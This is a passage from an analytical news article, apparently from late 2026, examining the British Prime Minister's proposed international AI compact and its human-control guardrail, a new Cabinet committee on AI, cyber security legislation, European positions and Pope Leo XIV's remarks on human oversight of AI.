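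The first of the four guardrails, human control, is the hardest to achieve. The EU's code treats loss of control as a risk to reduce, whereas Burnham wants people always to keep control. His institute had just told him that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend. Taken literally, this guardrail would therefore rule out some systems that companies already sell, or at least the more powerful ones they are building. Burnham did not draw that conclusion, and he called for no pause or ban and set no penalty for breaking any of the guardrails.

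A defender of the compact could answer that the guardrail is meant as a goal, and that people can keep control of an imperfect system if they notice its mistakes and can switch it off. That is a reasonable reading of "step in", but it makes the independent checks much more important, because somebody has to decide whether each developer could intervene in time.

Byrne wrote that his committee's report on AI safety, published a fortnight earlier, had set out many of the principles that Burnham "picked up". The timing supports his claim, and he was there to argue for the report when Burnham made his announcement. However, Byrne has an interest in claiming credit, and incident reports and outside checks were already familiar ideas in California, New York and Brussels. A draft of the four guardrails from before the committee reported would show how much Burnham took from the report.

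The compact also needs the agreement of governments that disagree about the danger. The closest precedent, the Bletchley Declaration, won wide agreement by leaving each government free to decide what to do. Trump has since dismissed the idea of guardrails, writing in September that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also says that people should be careful with AI, so he may be willing to sign a general sentence about human control, but accepting outside inspection of American companies would be a much larger step.

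Burnham hopes to have the compact signed at a summit in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. The first opportunity to discuss the institute's proposed standards was the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

### A committee before a law

In the meantime, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees let a small group of ministers take decisions for the whole government, so this one could settle disputes between a department that wants more data centres and one that worries about security. Its job is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", a description that gives neither aim priority.

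Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). One argument for this order is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British law could restrict what they sell in Britain but not what they train abroad. A law written first might also need rewriting if other countries later agreed on something different.

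The case for waiting for a global agreement is weaker than it looks, because the EU and three American states passed laws on powerful models without one. If Britain delays its own bill until the G20 has signed the compact, the bill will come no earlier than the end of 2027. Britain would also be more persuasive in asking other countries to accept independent checks if it required them at home. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations.

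He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties would fall mainly on organisations that attackers might target, rather than on developers of AI models.

Alex Sobel, who in March had proposed an emergency power to shut down AI systems, was among the MPs at the Liaison Committee. The government announced a far more modest amendment that day, which would commit ministers to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The government was responding to the attack on the pensions department, not to the institute's letter.

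Spending moved faster than legislation. The government's Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-based cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this would go to testing. ABC News put the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. The American body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in keeping with Trump's preferred term for AI.

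### Brussels, Paris and Berlin

The EU already had the kind of law that Burnham was postponing, the AI Act, and in August the European Commission gained full powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. A European leader's speech about extinction would add little to those rules. Fines or a demand for information under the Act would better show how seriously the Commission takes the rules.

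The compact would still need European support, because France, Germany, Italy and the EU all belong to the G20. In November 2023 the three national governments accepted the Bletchley Declaration and then opposed binding rules for foundation models. They might likewise accept the compact but oppose binding rules.

Some European officials also worry that Europe is falling behind in AI. The Straits Times linked to a story headlined "EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe's AI lag", in which the envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up. A government can worry about both falling behind and losing control of AI, as Burnham does, but the first worry is a reason to build faster, which makes the second harder to act on.

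### The Pope

Pope Leo XIV has brought a related message to people whom few safety researchers reach. His first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. It appeared in May 2026, before Burnham took office.

On 30 October, Pope Leo told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). He also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them.

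The Pope and the institute both want people to remain in control, but for different reasons. De Zoete and Burnikell fear that people may become unable to oversee AI. Leo's warning about personhood is that people who could still be held responsible might use a machine to avoid responsibility. His argument doesn't depend on believing that AI could end humanity, so it would be a mistake to count him among those who fear extinction.

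Leo was closer to Burnham on what to do next. He told the scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.
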